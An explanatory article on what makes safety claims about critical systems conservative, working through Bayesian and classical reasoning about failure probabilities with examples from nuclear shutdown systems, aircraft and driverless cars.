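# What makes a safety claim conservative: optimistic and pessimistic errors in high-stakes assessment

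## What is a conservative safety claim, and why do assessors want one?

A safety claim is a statement that some harm or failure is unlikely enough. Regulators ask for such claims before a nuclear plant starts up, an aircraft type carries passengers or a driverless car goes onto public roads. Assessors base them on tests, design documents and judgement, any of which can mislead. An optimistic error makes a system look safer than it is, or than the evidence supports, while a pessimistic error makes it look more dangerous. Engineers call a claim conservative when any error in it is pessimistic.

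Assessors want conservative claims because most people making a decision about safety would accept some error towards pessimism to avoid error towards optimism, which usually has worse consequences. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call this idea quite commonly accepted, but warn that the way to put it into practice is not obvious. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by and for UK nuclear operators, lists convenience as a reason for conservatism alongside uncertainty. For example, an assessor with a collection of sealed radioactive sources may treat every one as if it were the strongest, and so write one analysis instead of many. The guide also describes a drawback. If an analysis exaggerates an accident, the plant may send maintenance workers in for extra inspections, which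 expose them to radiation.

In the strict sense, a safety claim is conservative if its makers can guarantee, under stated assumptions, that any error in a named quantity is pessimistic. The looser definition, "on the safe side", is too vague to use in an argument.

### A bound and a confidence

The standard example is the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which sits idle until something goes wrong in the plant and it must act. Each such occasion is called a demand. Assessors are interested in the system's unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that it fails the next time it is needed. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ means one failure in ten thousand demands on average.

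When the system runs on software, the pfd expresses uncertainty about which circumstances will make the program fail and when the plant will produce them. Software does not wear out, and a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of the British reactor Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The software in its primary protection system was supposed to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware protection system. The regulators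 accepted 10⁻³, and extensive testing after the licensing supported it. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that, since the assessors were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, a claim of 10⁻³ was so conservative that the rest of the safety case could treat it as the true value. Nobody had made clear how much confidence counted as reasonable, or how the safety case should account for the remaining doubt.

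A safety claim needs two parts, a bound on the failure probability and a degree of confidence in that bound. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argued that assessors should state the confidence as a number too, since evidence rarely removes all doubt. An example of a complete claim is "The probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻³, with 99% confidence."

### From beliefs to numbers

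Most of the theory of conservative claims is Bayesian, which means that it treats the assessor's uncertainty about the pfd as a probability distribution. The prior is the set of probabilities that the assessor gives to the possible pfd values before seeing test or operating results. The posterior is the same set after seeing them. Suppose the prior puts weight wᵢ on the value xᵢ. A system with pfd xᵢ survives n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − xᵢ)ⁿ, so after n failure-free demands Bayes' theorem gives that value the new weight

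vᵢ = wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ / Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − xⱼ)ⁿ

Each success makes high pfd values less probable, because a system with a high pfd would probably have failed by now. If the prior is continuous, integrals replace the sums and nothing else changes.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example to which the formula can be applied. An assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ and does not specify where the other 10% lies. The assessor might be confident because the developers followed the strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Littlewood and colleagues have met this argument in practice but do not vouch for it. The assessor's statement, called the 90% example from here on, is a partial prior, meaning a justified statement that many complete priors satisfy.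 One such complete prior puts 90% probability on a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ and 10% on a pfd of 10⁻². For that prior, the numbers that decisions most often rest on are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Before testing | After 100 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pfd: the chance of failure on the next demand | Σ xᵢvᵢ | 0.00109 | 0.00049 |
| Confidence in a bound b, here 10⁻⁴ | Σ vᵢ over all xᵢ ≤ b | 90% | 96.1% |
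| Probability of survival through the next t demands, here 100 | Σ vᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ᵗ | 92.8% | 96.5% |

Before testing, this assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the chance of failure on the next demand is more than 10⁻³. Over nine-tenths of that chance comes from the 10% doubt. Bloomfield and his co-authors found the same gap among real experts when they asked twelve people from the field to judge a safety function described in a European nuclear research project. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that the pfd was below 10⁻², but the mean pfd implied by its judgements was about 10⁻².

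If we move the doubtful 10% from 10⁻² to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the mean before testing drops to 0.00011, a tenth of what it was, although the assessor's stated belief has not changed. A complete prior always adds assumptions that the assessor did not state, and here they determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, developed with collaborators, instead reports the most pessimistic value that any prior consistent with the stated belief can give.

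### Two meanings of confidence

"99% confidence" can also have a classical meaning, which describes the test and requires no prior. A system with a pfd of exactly b passes n demands with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, and a worse system is less likely to pass. If a system passes and (1 − b)ⁿ is 1% or less, a classical statistician has 99% confidence in the bound b, because a system that missed the bound would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. Bayesian confidence is the posterior probability that the bound holds for the system under assessment, and computing it requires a prior.

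People easily confuse classical confidence with Bayesian probability because the two sometimes give nearly the same numbers. Supporting a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ with 99% classical confidence takes 4,603 failure-free demands. Bishop and colleagues put the figure at 4,602 and explain it in Bayesian terms, as a probability of only 0.01 that the pfd is greater than 10⁻³. Bayes' theorem gives exactly their figure from a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1. That prior is strange for a reactor protection system, since it gives even odds that the system fails on more than half of its demands.

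With other priors, the two kinds of confidence differ. Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as American human drivers, whose rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A widely cited RAND Corporation study gave the classical answer, 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, even if the rest of the prior is as pessimistic as possible. An assessor who starts out 10% confident of this needs 476 million. The classical figure does not measure how probable it is that this car is safe, so it is neither cautious nor incautious as a statement about the car.

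### Three things people call conservative

Many people take "conservative" to mean that the reported probability of failure on demand (pfd) is higher than the real one. An assessor cannot check this, because nobody knows the real pfd, and if anyone did, the assessment would be unnecessary. A long record without failures makes high values less credible, but it doesn't establish the exact value.

"Conservative" can also mean that a figure is at least as bad as the evidence and the stated assumptions require. An assessor can check this because the evidence is on file and the assumptions are in the safety case. A colleague who doubts the figure can redo the reasoning.

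A claim can be conservative in either sense without being conservative in the other. If a manufacturer claims a pfd of 10⁻³ based on a sales brochure, and the true pfd happens to be 10⁻⁵, the claim is pessimistic relative to the true pfd but optimistic relative to the evidence. Conversely, an assessor may have excellent grounds for 99% Bayesian confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³. If the 99% is well judged, about one such system in a hundred will still be worse than that bound.

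People also call a decision conservative. A regulator may fully accept an estimate and still refuse the licence or require a backup system. Anyone can check whether such a decision followed a declared rule, but whether the rule is strict enough depends on how much risk people are willing to bear, which cannot be determined from test results.

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a European Food Safety Authority document, divides the work behind a conservative estimate between decision-makers and assessors. The decision-maker names the quantity, its acceptable limit, and the largest acceptable probability of values beyond that limit. The assessor derives a figure that satisfies both the limit and the probability. Assessors who simply label a figure "conservative" have taken over part of the decision without telling anyone. The document also borrows the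 term coverage from chemical risk assessment, for the probability that the real value is less adverse than the estimate. Coverage is the closest an assessor can get to checking an estimate against the truth, but it is still a judgement based on the evidence.

To check a claim against the evidence, assessors need a fixed point of comparison, and they do not always have one. The Safety Case Forum defines a conservative result as one that bounds the best estimate on the safe side, such as a reported dose of 60 millisieverts where the best estimate is 15, but concedes that "best estimate" might mean the mean, the median or the most likely value. These can differ widely for failure probabilities. In one belief curve drawn by Bloomfield and colleagues, the most likely probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.003, but the mean is 0.01 because the curve has a long tail of higher values. A reported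 pfd of 0.005 would be conservative relative to the most likely value but optimistic relative to the mean.

### When failures are too rare to count

The choice of prior matters largely because data on critical systems are seldom plentiful. With enough data, different priors would lead to nearly the same posterior. To support a bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd), a classical test requires roughly 3 divided by the bound in failure-free demands for 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by the bound for 99%. At 99% confidence, that is 46,000 demands for a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and 4.6 billion for 10⁻⁹.

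These figures assume that the tests represent real use, that the testers recognise every failure, and that each demand has the same chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the last assumption for most software. Their example is a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. If they are right about a given system, even the 46,000 demands are weaker evidence than they seem.

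Even if the assumptions hold, testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability. The best-known case in Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) is the requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft. The paper considers an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), so a thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

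Running many copies at once does not make life testing practical for systems that must be extremely reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long NASA-style life testing would take for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. To see a single failure, testers would wait more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli found an exception for a system that receives one input a month in service but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, which would need only about 16 days. The exception does not help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. Shutdown systems are closer to it, since real demands are rare and testers can simulate them. This is one reason a bound of 10⁻³ at Sizewell B could be tested directly.

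For the more extreme requirements, confidence has to come from evidence other than the test, such as the quality of the design, the developers' record, and proofs about the program. This evidence enters the assessment through the observer's prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which the observer wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. The observer must, in effect, already believe in the million hours before the test begins. Strong prior beliefs are also hard to justify from experience. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer started out ignorant of its merits, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes in eight projects.

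*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) shows how the leftover doubt affects a claim of extreme safety. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a new aircraft type has a probability of catastrophic failure of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, and is sure that if this is wrong the probability is no worse than 10⁻³. The upper bound on the chance of an accident on the next flight is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵. That is ten thousand times the certified figure, and lowering the certified figure would barely change it. Such doubt has a basis in experience. Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful assessments proved badly wrong, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses behind such claims as "so often wrong". Both the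 99% and the 10⁻³ are judgements. If the doubt should have been 10%, the bound rises to about 10⁻⁴.

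## Why does assuming the worst not guarantee caution?

Assuming the worst possible value for every unknown does not guarantee a conservative claim. Before anyone has tested the system, this method gives figures too pessimistic to use. Once the system has passed even a single test, the method can give figures that are far too optimistic.

### The arithmetic of leftover doubt

In the 90% example, the assessor does not say where a tenth of the belief lies. The worst possible pfd is 1, which means that the system fails every time. Suppose we put the doubtful tenth there and the remaining nine-tenths at 10⁻⁴, the highest value the assessor's statement allows for them. The mean pfd is then

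0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10009

No prior that fits the statement has a higher mean, so this figure is strictly conservative before testing. It is also useless, because no regulator would license a reactor whose shutdown system has a one in ten chance of failing when needed.

Bishop and colleagues reach the same figure for a new aircraft type in the slides for their 2024 paper on inevitable doubt. With 90% confidence in an advertised accident probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight, and no limit on how high the probability could be if that claim is wrong, the upper bound on the probability of an accident on the first flight is about 0.1.

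Strigini uses an example about frequencies to explain why doubt about an aircraft type adds to a passenger's risk, even though the type has only one accident probability and the doubt is a state of mind. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it accepts a risk of up to about 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the bad models. The arithmetic is the same as before. The result is a hundred times lower than 0.1 only because Strigini assumes that a bad model crashes on one flight in a hundred, not on every flight.

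A pfd of 1 can occur in practice. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, point out that complex systems sometimes fail on first operational use. Their examples include the control system of Altona railway station and the Ariane V rocket, whose probability of failure per mission they put at 1. They conclude that an assessor of a complex system must allow for a small probability that its pfd is very high. But they reject simply assuming a worst-case pfd, because this would predict unacceptably low reliability even for a system that is probably quite reliable.

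### A safety margin does not cover the doubt

One informal way engineers deal with doubt is to claim much less than the evidence seems to support, as in the step from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ at Sizewell B. Bishop and colleagues, in their 2011 paper, also quote a version with a wider margin, in which an assessor who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵ can reasonably be certain that it is below 10⁻³.

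The margin between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ is a factor of 100, which sounds generous. However, if the remaining 1% of belief sits at a pfd of 1, the mean is

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

This is ten times the figure the assessor wanted to use. The margin fails because it only affects the part of the belief that was already favourable. The worst-case mean is never smaller than the doubt about the bound, whatever bound the assessor can support, and here that doubt is 1%.

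To justify a 10⁻³ chance of failure on the next demand, an assessor who claims 10⁻⁵ needs 99.90% confidence in that claim. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who claims only 10⁻⁴ needs 99.91%. Making the claim ten times stronger therefore reduces the required confidence by only about 0.01 percentage points. Few people would take "reasonably confident", the phrase used in the Sizewell B argument, to mean a doubt of less than one in a thousand. If the target is 10⁻⁵, the assessor needs more than 99.999% confidence in a failure probability even lower than that. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts are unlikely ever to express such confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

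One way to rescue the rule is to limit how wrong the assessor can be. Bloomfield and colleagues mention the possibility of being sure that the claim is not wrong by more than a factor of 100. For a claim of 10⁻⁵, the pfd would then be at most 10⁻³ even in the doubtful case, and the mean would be at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

The rule now works, but only because the new assumption is the same as its conclusion. If the assessor is sure that a claim of 10⁻⁵ is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, they are already sure that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³. They need a reason for this certainty, and 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵ does not give them one. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves describe assumptions of this kind as harder to defend than the worst-case assumption that the pfd is 1.

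A weaker limit is enough if the assessor only wants the mean to stay below 10⁻³. The pfd in the doubtful 1% can then be as high as about 0.099. The assessor must therefore be sure that the system would work on at least nine demands out of ten even if the whole argument for 10⁻⁵ were wrong. This claim is modest, but it needs evidence that does not depend on that argument. Strigini observes that safety analyses often contain unused material that could support such a backup claim. For example, analysts may be able to show that the accident probability is no worse than 10⁻⁴ even if their primary claim of 10⁻⁷ is mistaken. This material would be superfluous if the primary claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right.

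Testing can also make the rule workable. Bishop and colleagues proved a result in 2011 which implies that the worst possible mean pfd for the assessor with 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵ falls to about 0.0008 after only four failure-free demands. The calculation is sound only if the assessor does not keep the doubtful 1% at a pfd of 1.

### How one passed test reverses the order

Suppose the system in the 90% example faces one realistic test demand and works. The table shows how this result changes two complete priors. Both put 90% of the belief at 10⁻⁴, so both fit the assessor's statement, but they put the remaining 10% at different values.

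| Step | Doubtful tenth at pfd = 1 | Doubtful tenth at pfd = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pfd before the test | 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10009 | 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05009 |
| Probability that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ and the system passes | 0.9 × 0.9999 = 0.89991 | 0.9 × 0.9999 = 0.89991 |
| Probability that the pfd is the doubtful value and the system passes | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Total probability of a pass | 0.89991 | 0.94991 |
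| Doubt left after the pass | 0 | 0.05 / 0.94991 = 5.3% |
| Mean pfd after the pass | 0.0001 | 0.0264 |

Before the test, the prior with the doubt at 1 is twice as pessimistic as the one with the doubt at 0.5. After the system passes one test, its mean is about 260 times lower than the other's. A system that always fails cannot pass a test, so a single success eliminates the doubtful tenth and leaves only 10⁻⁴. A system that fails half the time has an even chance of passing, so more than half of the doubt remains after a success.

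An assessor who assumed the worst was 90% sure of the 10⁻⁴ bound before the test and is completely sure of it afterwards. The assessor's stated belief does not justify this certainty, because another prior that fits the belief equally well still gives a mean of 0.0264. The figure of 10⁻⁴ is therefore an optimistic error, measured against the evidence.

Moving the doubtful tenth of the probability from 1 to slightly below 1 does not solve the problem. If it is placed at a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.999, the mean pfd after one passed test is about 0.0002, still more than a hundred times lower than if it were placed at 0.5. After a second passed test, the mean is back to about 0.0001.

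Strigini and Wright make the general point that when a system has passed its tests, a more pessimistic prior need not lead to a more pessimistic posterior. In the most extreme case they describe, an assessor believes that a system is either perfect or certain to fail, with a 1% probability of certain failure. The mean probability of failure on demand is 0.01, which would be poor for a protection system. But after one success the assessor must conclude that the system is perfect, and no later success could increase that confidence.

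Bishop and colleagues tabulated in 2011 the highest possible mean pfd for an assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁴. It is 0.100 before any demands and still 0.027 after one failure-free demand. An assessor who had assigned the remaining 10% probability to a pfd of 1 would report only 0.0005 after that demand. That assignment is the worst case only until the system's first success.

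### Moderately bad values survive longest

A high pfd has two effects on the mean after testing. It makes failure on the next demand more likely, which raises the mean, but it also makes the record of success harder to explain, so Bayes' theorem gives it less weight. If the doubtful value is z and the system has passed n tests, its contribution to the mean is roughly proportional to

z(1 − z)ⁿ

The product is zero when z is 0, because such a system does no harm. If n is above zero, the product is also zero when z is 1, because such a system could not have passed. It is largest at z = 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 after one test and about 0.01 after a hundred. Testing easily rules out the most extreme possibilities, but moderately bad ones can survive it and still be bad enough to matter.

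The next table gives the mean pfd in the 90% example with the doubtful 10% of the belief at each of five values and the other 90% at 10⁻⁴.

| Doubtful tenth at | Before testing | After 1 pass | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pfd = 1 | 0.10009 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| pfd = 0.5 | 0.05009 | 0.02641 | 0.00015 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| pfd = 0.1 | 0.01009 | 0.00918 | 0.00383 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
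| pfd = 0.01 | 0.00109 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 | 0.00049 | 0.00010 |
| pfd = 0.001 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 | 0.00018 | 0.00014 |

The highest figure moves down one row with each column. A doubtful value of 0.5 is the most cautious choice of the five after one test, but after ten tests it gives a mean 25 times lower than a doubtful value of 0.1. A doubtful value of 0.001 seems almost too optimistic before testing, but it gives the highest mean after a thousand passes. No single bad value chosen at the start remains the most cautious choice as the number of tests grows.

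For this reason, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes the conservatism of such inference as "relative, not absolute". Whether a prior is conservative depends partly on what the assessor has observed. The assessor's actual belief is the partial prior, here the 90% statement. It stays the same as the tests go on, but the complete prior that interprets it most pessimistically changes.

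An assessor could avoid this problem by ignoring the tests and always reporting 0.10009. That figure would never be optimistic, given the stated belief and a record of successes. However, a system that had handled a million demands without failure would then look as dangerous as an untested one, and nobody would have a reason to pay for testing.

### Fixed worst cases in operation

The same mistake can occur after a system enters service, when evidence arrives slowly and the assessor may not think of it as a test. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop and colleagues warn that as safe operation accumulates, a fixed worst-case value quickly becomes unbelievable, so it is "no longer conservative". The warning applies to their own aircraft example, which has 99% confidence in 10⁻⁹ and a worst case of 10⁻³.

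Suppose the aircraft type completes 10,000 flights without an accident. If its accident probability were 10⁻³ per flight, the chance of such a record would be about 1 in 22,000. An assessor who keeps the doubtful 1% at 10⁻³ will therefore discard nearly all of the doubt and report a mean accident probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, close to the certified figure. But an aircraft with an accident probability of 10⁻⁴ would complete 10,000 flights safely more than a third of the time. With the doubtful 1% at that value, the mean is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, some 250 times higher. The original worst case was a reasonable assumption for the first flight, but it is optimistic after 10,000 safe ones.

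Bishop and colleagues correct this by letting the doubtful value shift as the record grows. Their slides plot a curve for each possible prior, showing how the estimated risk falls with experience. The conservative bound is the highest curve at each point, and it falls much more slowly than the curve for a fixed bad value. In one of their examples, an assessor starts with 80% confidence that the accident probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per mission. The assessor needs 1,000 accident-free missions to bring the bound on the mean down to 10⁻⁴. If the assessor had instead fixed the doubtful 20% at 10⁻², the same record would appear to support a mean of about 10⁻⁵.

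Limiting how bad things could be is still useful with this method. Saying that the pfd is at most 10⁻² if the main claim is wrong remains a valid constraint however long the record becomes, because it allows for every lower value, but saying that it is exactly 10⁻² becomes optimistic once the record makes that value implausible. In the 90% example, a justified upper limit of 10⁻² reduces the worst-case mean before testing from 0.10009 to 0.00109. After about a hundred successes, the most damaging value has dropped below 10⁻² anyway, so the limit makes no further difference.

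This affects where developers should spend their effort. A stronger main claim held with the same confidence barely lowers the bound in early operation, though it helps in the very long run because the bound gradually approaches the main claim. A backup claim helps at the start, when the bound is highest. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) argue that evidence for even modest levels of safety can let an assessor make stronger claims during this period. They also think the arithmetic gives a firmer basis for how authorities already allow critical systems to begin operating. Operators usually introduce a new type in small numbers and watch it closely, so few people are exposed while the bound is still high.

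The calculation depends on how much doubt assessors start with, and they have little evidence for choosing that amount. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often accepted safety claims in their industry have proved wrong, and how badly.

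## How does a theorem find the most pessimistic conclusion the evidence allows?

Moving the doubtful value as the record grows avoids the error of a fixed worst case, but it doesn't prove that the result is the worst possible. The priors compared so far put the whole doubtful tenth of the belief at a single value. An assessor could also split it between two values, spread it along a curve, or move some of the other nine-tenths below 10⁻⁴. Infinitely many priors fit the statement in the 90% example, so conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses a mathematical proof to find the most pessimistic one instead of trying them all.

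### The search

An assessor who uses CBI first writes down the partial prior, which should contain only statements that the evidence can justify. The assessor then chooses the quantity of interest, since different quantities can have different worst-case priors. The next step is to write the posterior value of that quantity for an arbitrary complete prior F. If the system has passed n demands without failure, this value is a ratio of two integrals:

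posterior value = ∫ q(x)(1 − x)ⁿ dF(x) / ∫ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x)

Here x runs over the possible pfd values from 0 to 1. The bottom integral is the probability of the failure-free record. q(x) is the value the quantity of interest would have if the pfd were known to be x. For the mean pfd, q(x) is x. For confidence in a bound b, it is 1 when x is at most b and 0 otherwise. For the chance of surviving t more demands, it is (1 − x)ᵗ.

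Only F is unknown. The assessor looks for the F that fits the partial prior and makes the ratio as bad as possible, then reports the resulting value. This is the highest possible value for a mean pfd, and the lowest for a confidence or a survival probability.

### Why a few points are enough

The search looks hopeless, because a prior can have any shape. It becomes manageable if we pick a trial figure c and ask whether the posterior mean pfd could be that high. Rearranging the ratio shows that a prior F gives a mean of c or more exactly when

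∫ (x − c)(1 − x)ⁿ dF(x) ≥ 0

The left side is an average of the expression (x − c)(1 − x)ⁿ, weighted by the prior. In the 90% example, the partial prior fixes how much weight lies on each side of 10⁻⁴, but not where on that side it lies. Moving all the weight on one side to the value where the expression is largest on that side cannot lower the average. So if any prior reaches a mean of c, a prior with one point on each side of 10⁻⁴ reaches it too.

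Suppose the system in the 90% example has passed one demand. The best place for the nine-tenths is then 10⁻⁴, and the best place for the remaining tenth is (1 + c)/2. The table uses three values of c.

| Trial mean c | Place of the doubtful tenth | Its contribution | Contribution of the nine-tenths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.510 | +0.0240 | −0.0179 | +0.0061 |
| 0.0264 | 0.513 | +0.0237 | −0.0237 | 0 |
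| 0.03 | 0.515 | +0.0235 | −0.0269 | −0.0034 |

The highest mean that any prior can give is 0.0264, where the two contributions cancel. A mean of 0.02 is possible because the total is positive, but at 0.03 even the most favourable placement leaves the total below zero.

Salako and Muhammad proved a general version in 2025. Their partial prior divides the range of pfd values into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. They showed that for every complete prior, another prior that puts each interval's probability at a single point gives the same posterior value for any chosen quantity that varies continuously with the pfd. An assessor who has given probabilities for three intervals therefore needs to search only for the positions of three points.

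### The theorem for the mean

Bishop and colleagues published the first CBI theorem in 2011. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the pfd is at most y, and the system then passes n demands. The worst-case prior puts probability θ at y and the rest at a worse value z, so the highest possible mean pfd is

[θy(1 − y)ⁿ + (1 − θ)z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [θ(1 − y)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)ⁿ]

with z chosen to make this as large as possible. If c is the resulting mean, the argument above gives z = (1 + nc)/(n + 1). The bad point therefore starts at 1 and moves down towards y as n grows.

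Bishop and colleagues derived the two points differently, using the fact that the mean pfd after n passes equals 1 minus the ratio of the probability of passing n + 1 demands to the probability of passing n. They concentrated all the belief on each side of y at a single value, chosen to keep the probability of passing n + 1 demands unchanged. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, this cannot lower the probability of passing n demands, so the ratio cannot rise and the mean pfd cannot fall.

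For the 90% example, the theorem gives these figures:

| Failure-free demands | Worst doubtful value z | Doubt remaining there | Highest possible mean pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.10009 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 5.1% | 0.0264 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 4.0% | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.0104 | 3.8% | 0.00049 |
| 1,000 | 0.00114 | 3.8% | 0.00014 |
| 10,000 | 0.00020 | 3.8% | 0.000104 |

The third column shows that the doubt in the worst case hardly shrinks after the first few demands. More testing still makes the doubt less harmful, because it can remain only at lower and lower pfd values. As a result, the highest possible mean exceeds 10⁻⁴ by about 0.04/n, so ten times as many passes cut the excess to a tenth.

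A shutdown system can feasibly be tested on a thousand demands, and if none fails, the worst-case mean falls from a useless 0.1 to within 40% of the assessor's original bound. An assessor who starts out more confident needs fewer tests. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. The worst-case mean is about 0.0105 before testing, and 50 failure-free demands reduce it to 0.00057.

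The worst-case mean never drops below y, however long the record becomes. The partial prior allows all the favourable belief to be placed exactly at y, and no run of successes can rule that out. Bishop and colleagues accept that a real expert would probably find this too pessimistic after a very long record. To claim less than y, the assessor has to justify a further belief, such as some probability that the system has no faults.

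That kind of belief also leads to a simpler formula. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, considered an assessor with confidence θ that an underwater robot cannot fail catastrophically from a certain unsafe state. After n moves out of that state without a catastrophe, the mean probability of catastrophe per move is at most

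(1 − θ)/(θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ at 90%, this is again about 0.04/n, since zero now takes the place of 10⁻⁴. The researchers tested the method on simulated missions with the true probability set to 10⁻⁵. After 49 missions, the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which erred on the pessimistic side, but one simulation cannot show how often that would happen.

### The theorem for confidence in a bound

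Regulators often want confidence in a bound rather than a mean. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues published a theorem that covers this case and, unlike earlier CBI theorems, allows for recorded failures. They developed it for driverless cars, so x is now the probability of a fatality per mile.

In the partial prior, the assessor has confidence θ that the car meets a design goal g and is certain that the fatality rate is no lower than some floor. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway however good the software is. The assessor wants to know how confident they can be, after n miles and k fatalities, that the rate meets a bound b that is less strict than the goal. The proof has three stages.

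1. Zhao and colleagues divide the possible rates into those that meet the goal, those between the goal and the bound, and those worse than the bound. For any prior, they show that another prior with one point in each range gives the same confidence in the bound.
2. They then move all the belief in the middle range to the range beyond the bound. Belief in the middle range supports the claim, so moving it can only lower the confidence. This leaves two points, with probability θ on a rate that meets the goal and 1 − θ on a rate that breaks the bound.
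3. Finally, they choose the two rates. They put the good point where it makes the record as improbable as possible, and the bad point where it makes the record as probable as possible. Bayes' theorem then favours the bad point as much as the partial prior allows.

If there have been no fatalities, the good point goes to g, the least safe rate that still meets the goal. The bad point goes just beyond b, because a car that barely breaks the bound is the most likely of the unsafe cars to produce a clean record. The lowest possible odds that the bound holds are then

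θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − g)/(1 − b))ⁿ

For example, the assessor in the 90% example starts with odds of 9 to 1 on a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. For 95% confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 830 failure-free demands, compared with about 3,000 for the classical test.

Testing cannot raise the worst-case confidence in the goal. All the doubt could lie just above 10⁻⁴, where the test record would be almost as likely as at 10⁻⁴, so the worst-case confidence stays at 90% even after a million passes. For any bound stricter than the goal, the worst-case confidence is zero, because the partial prior doesn't support it.

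### How far must a driverless car drive?

In the 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the 275 million fatality-free miles that the classical test requires. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale.

Zhao and colleagues put the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile into their theorem as the bound, with a design goal a hundred times lower. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in that goal must raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Each fatality-free mile multiplies the odds by about 1 + (b − g), so the mileage is

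n ≈ ln(19/9)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million

RAND's imaginary fleet would finish in a little over three years. An assessor with 10% confidence starts from odds of 1 to 9, so the logarithm becomes ln 171 and the required mileage becomes 476 million. If this assessor stopped at RAND's 275 million miles, the worst-case confidence would be 68%.

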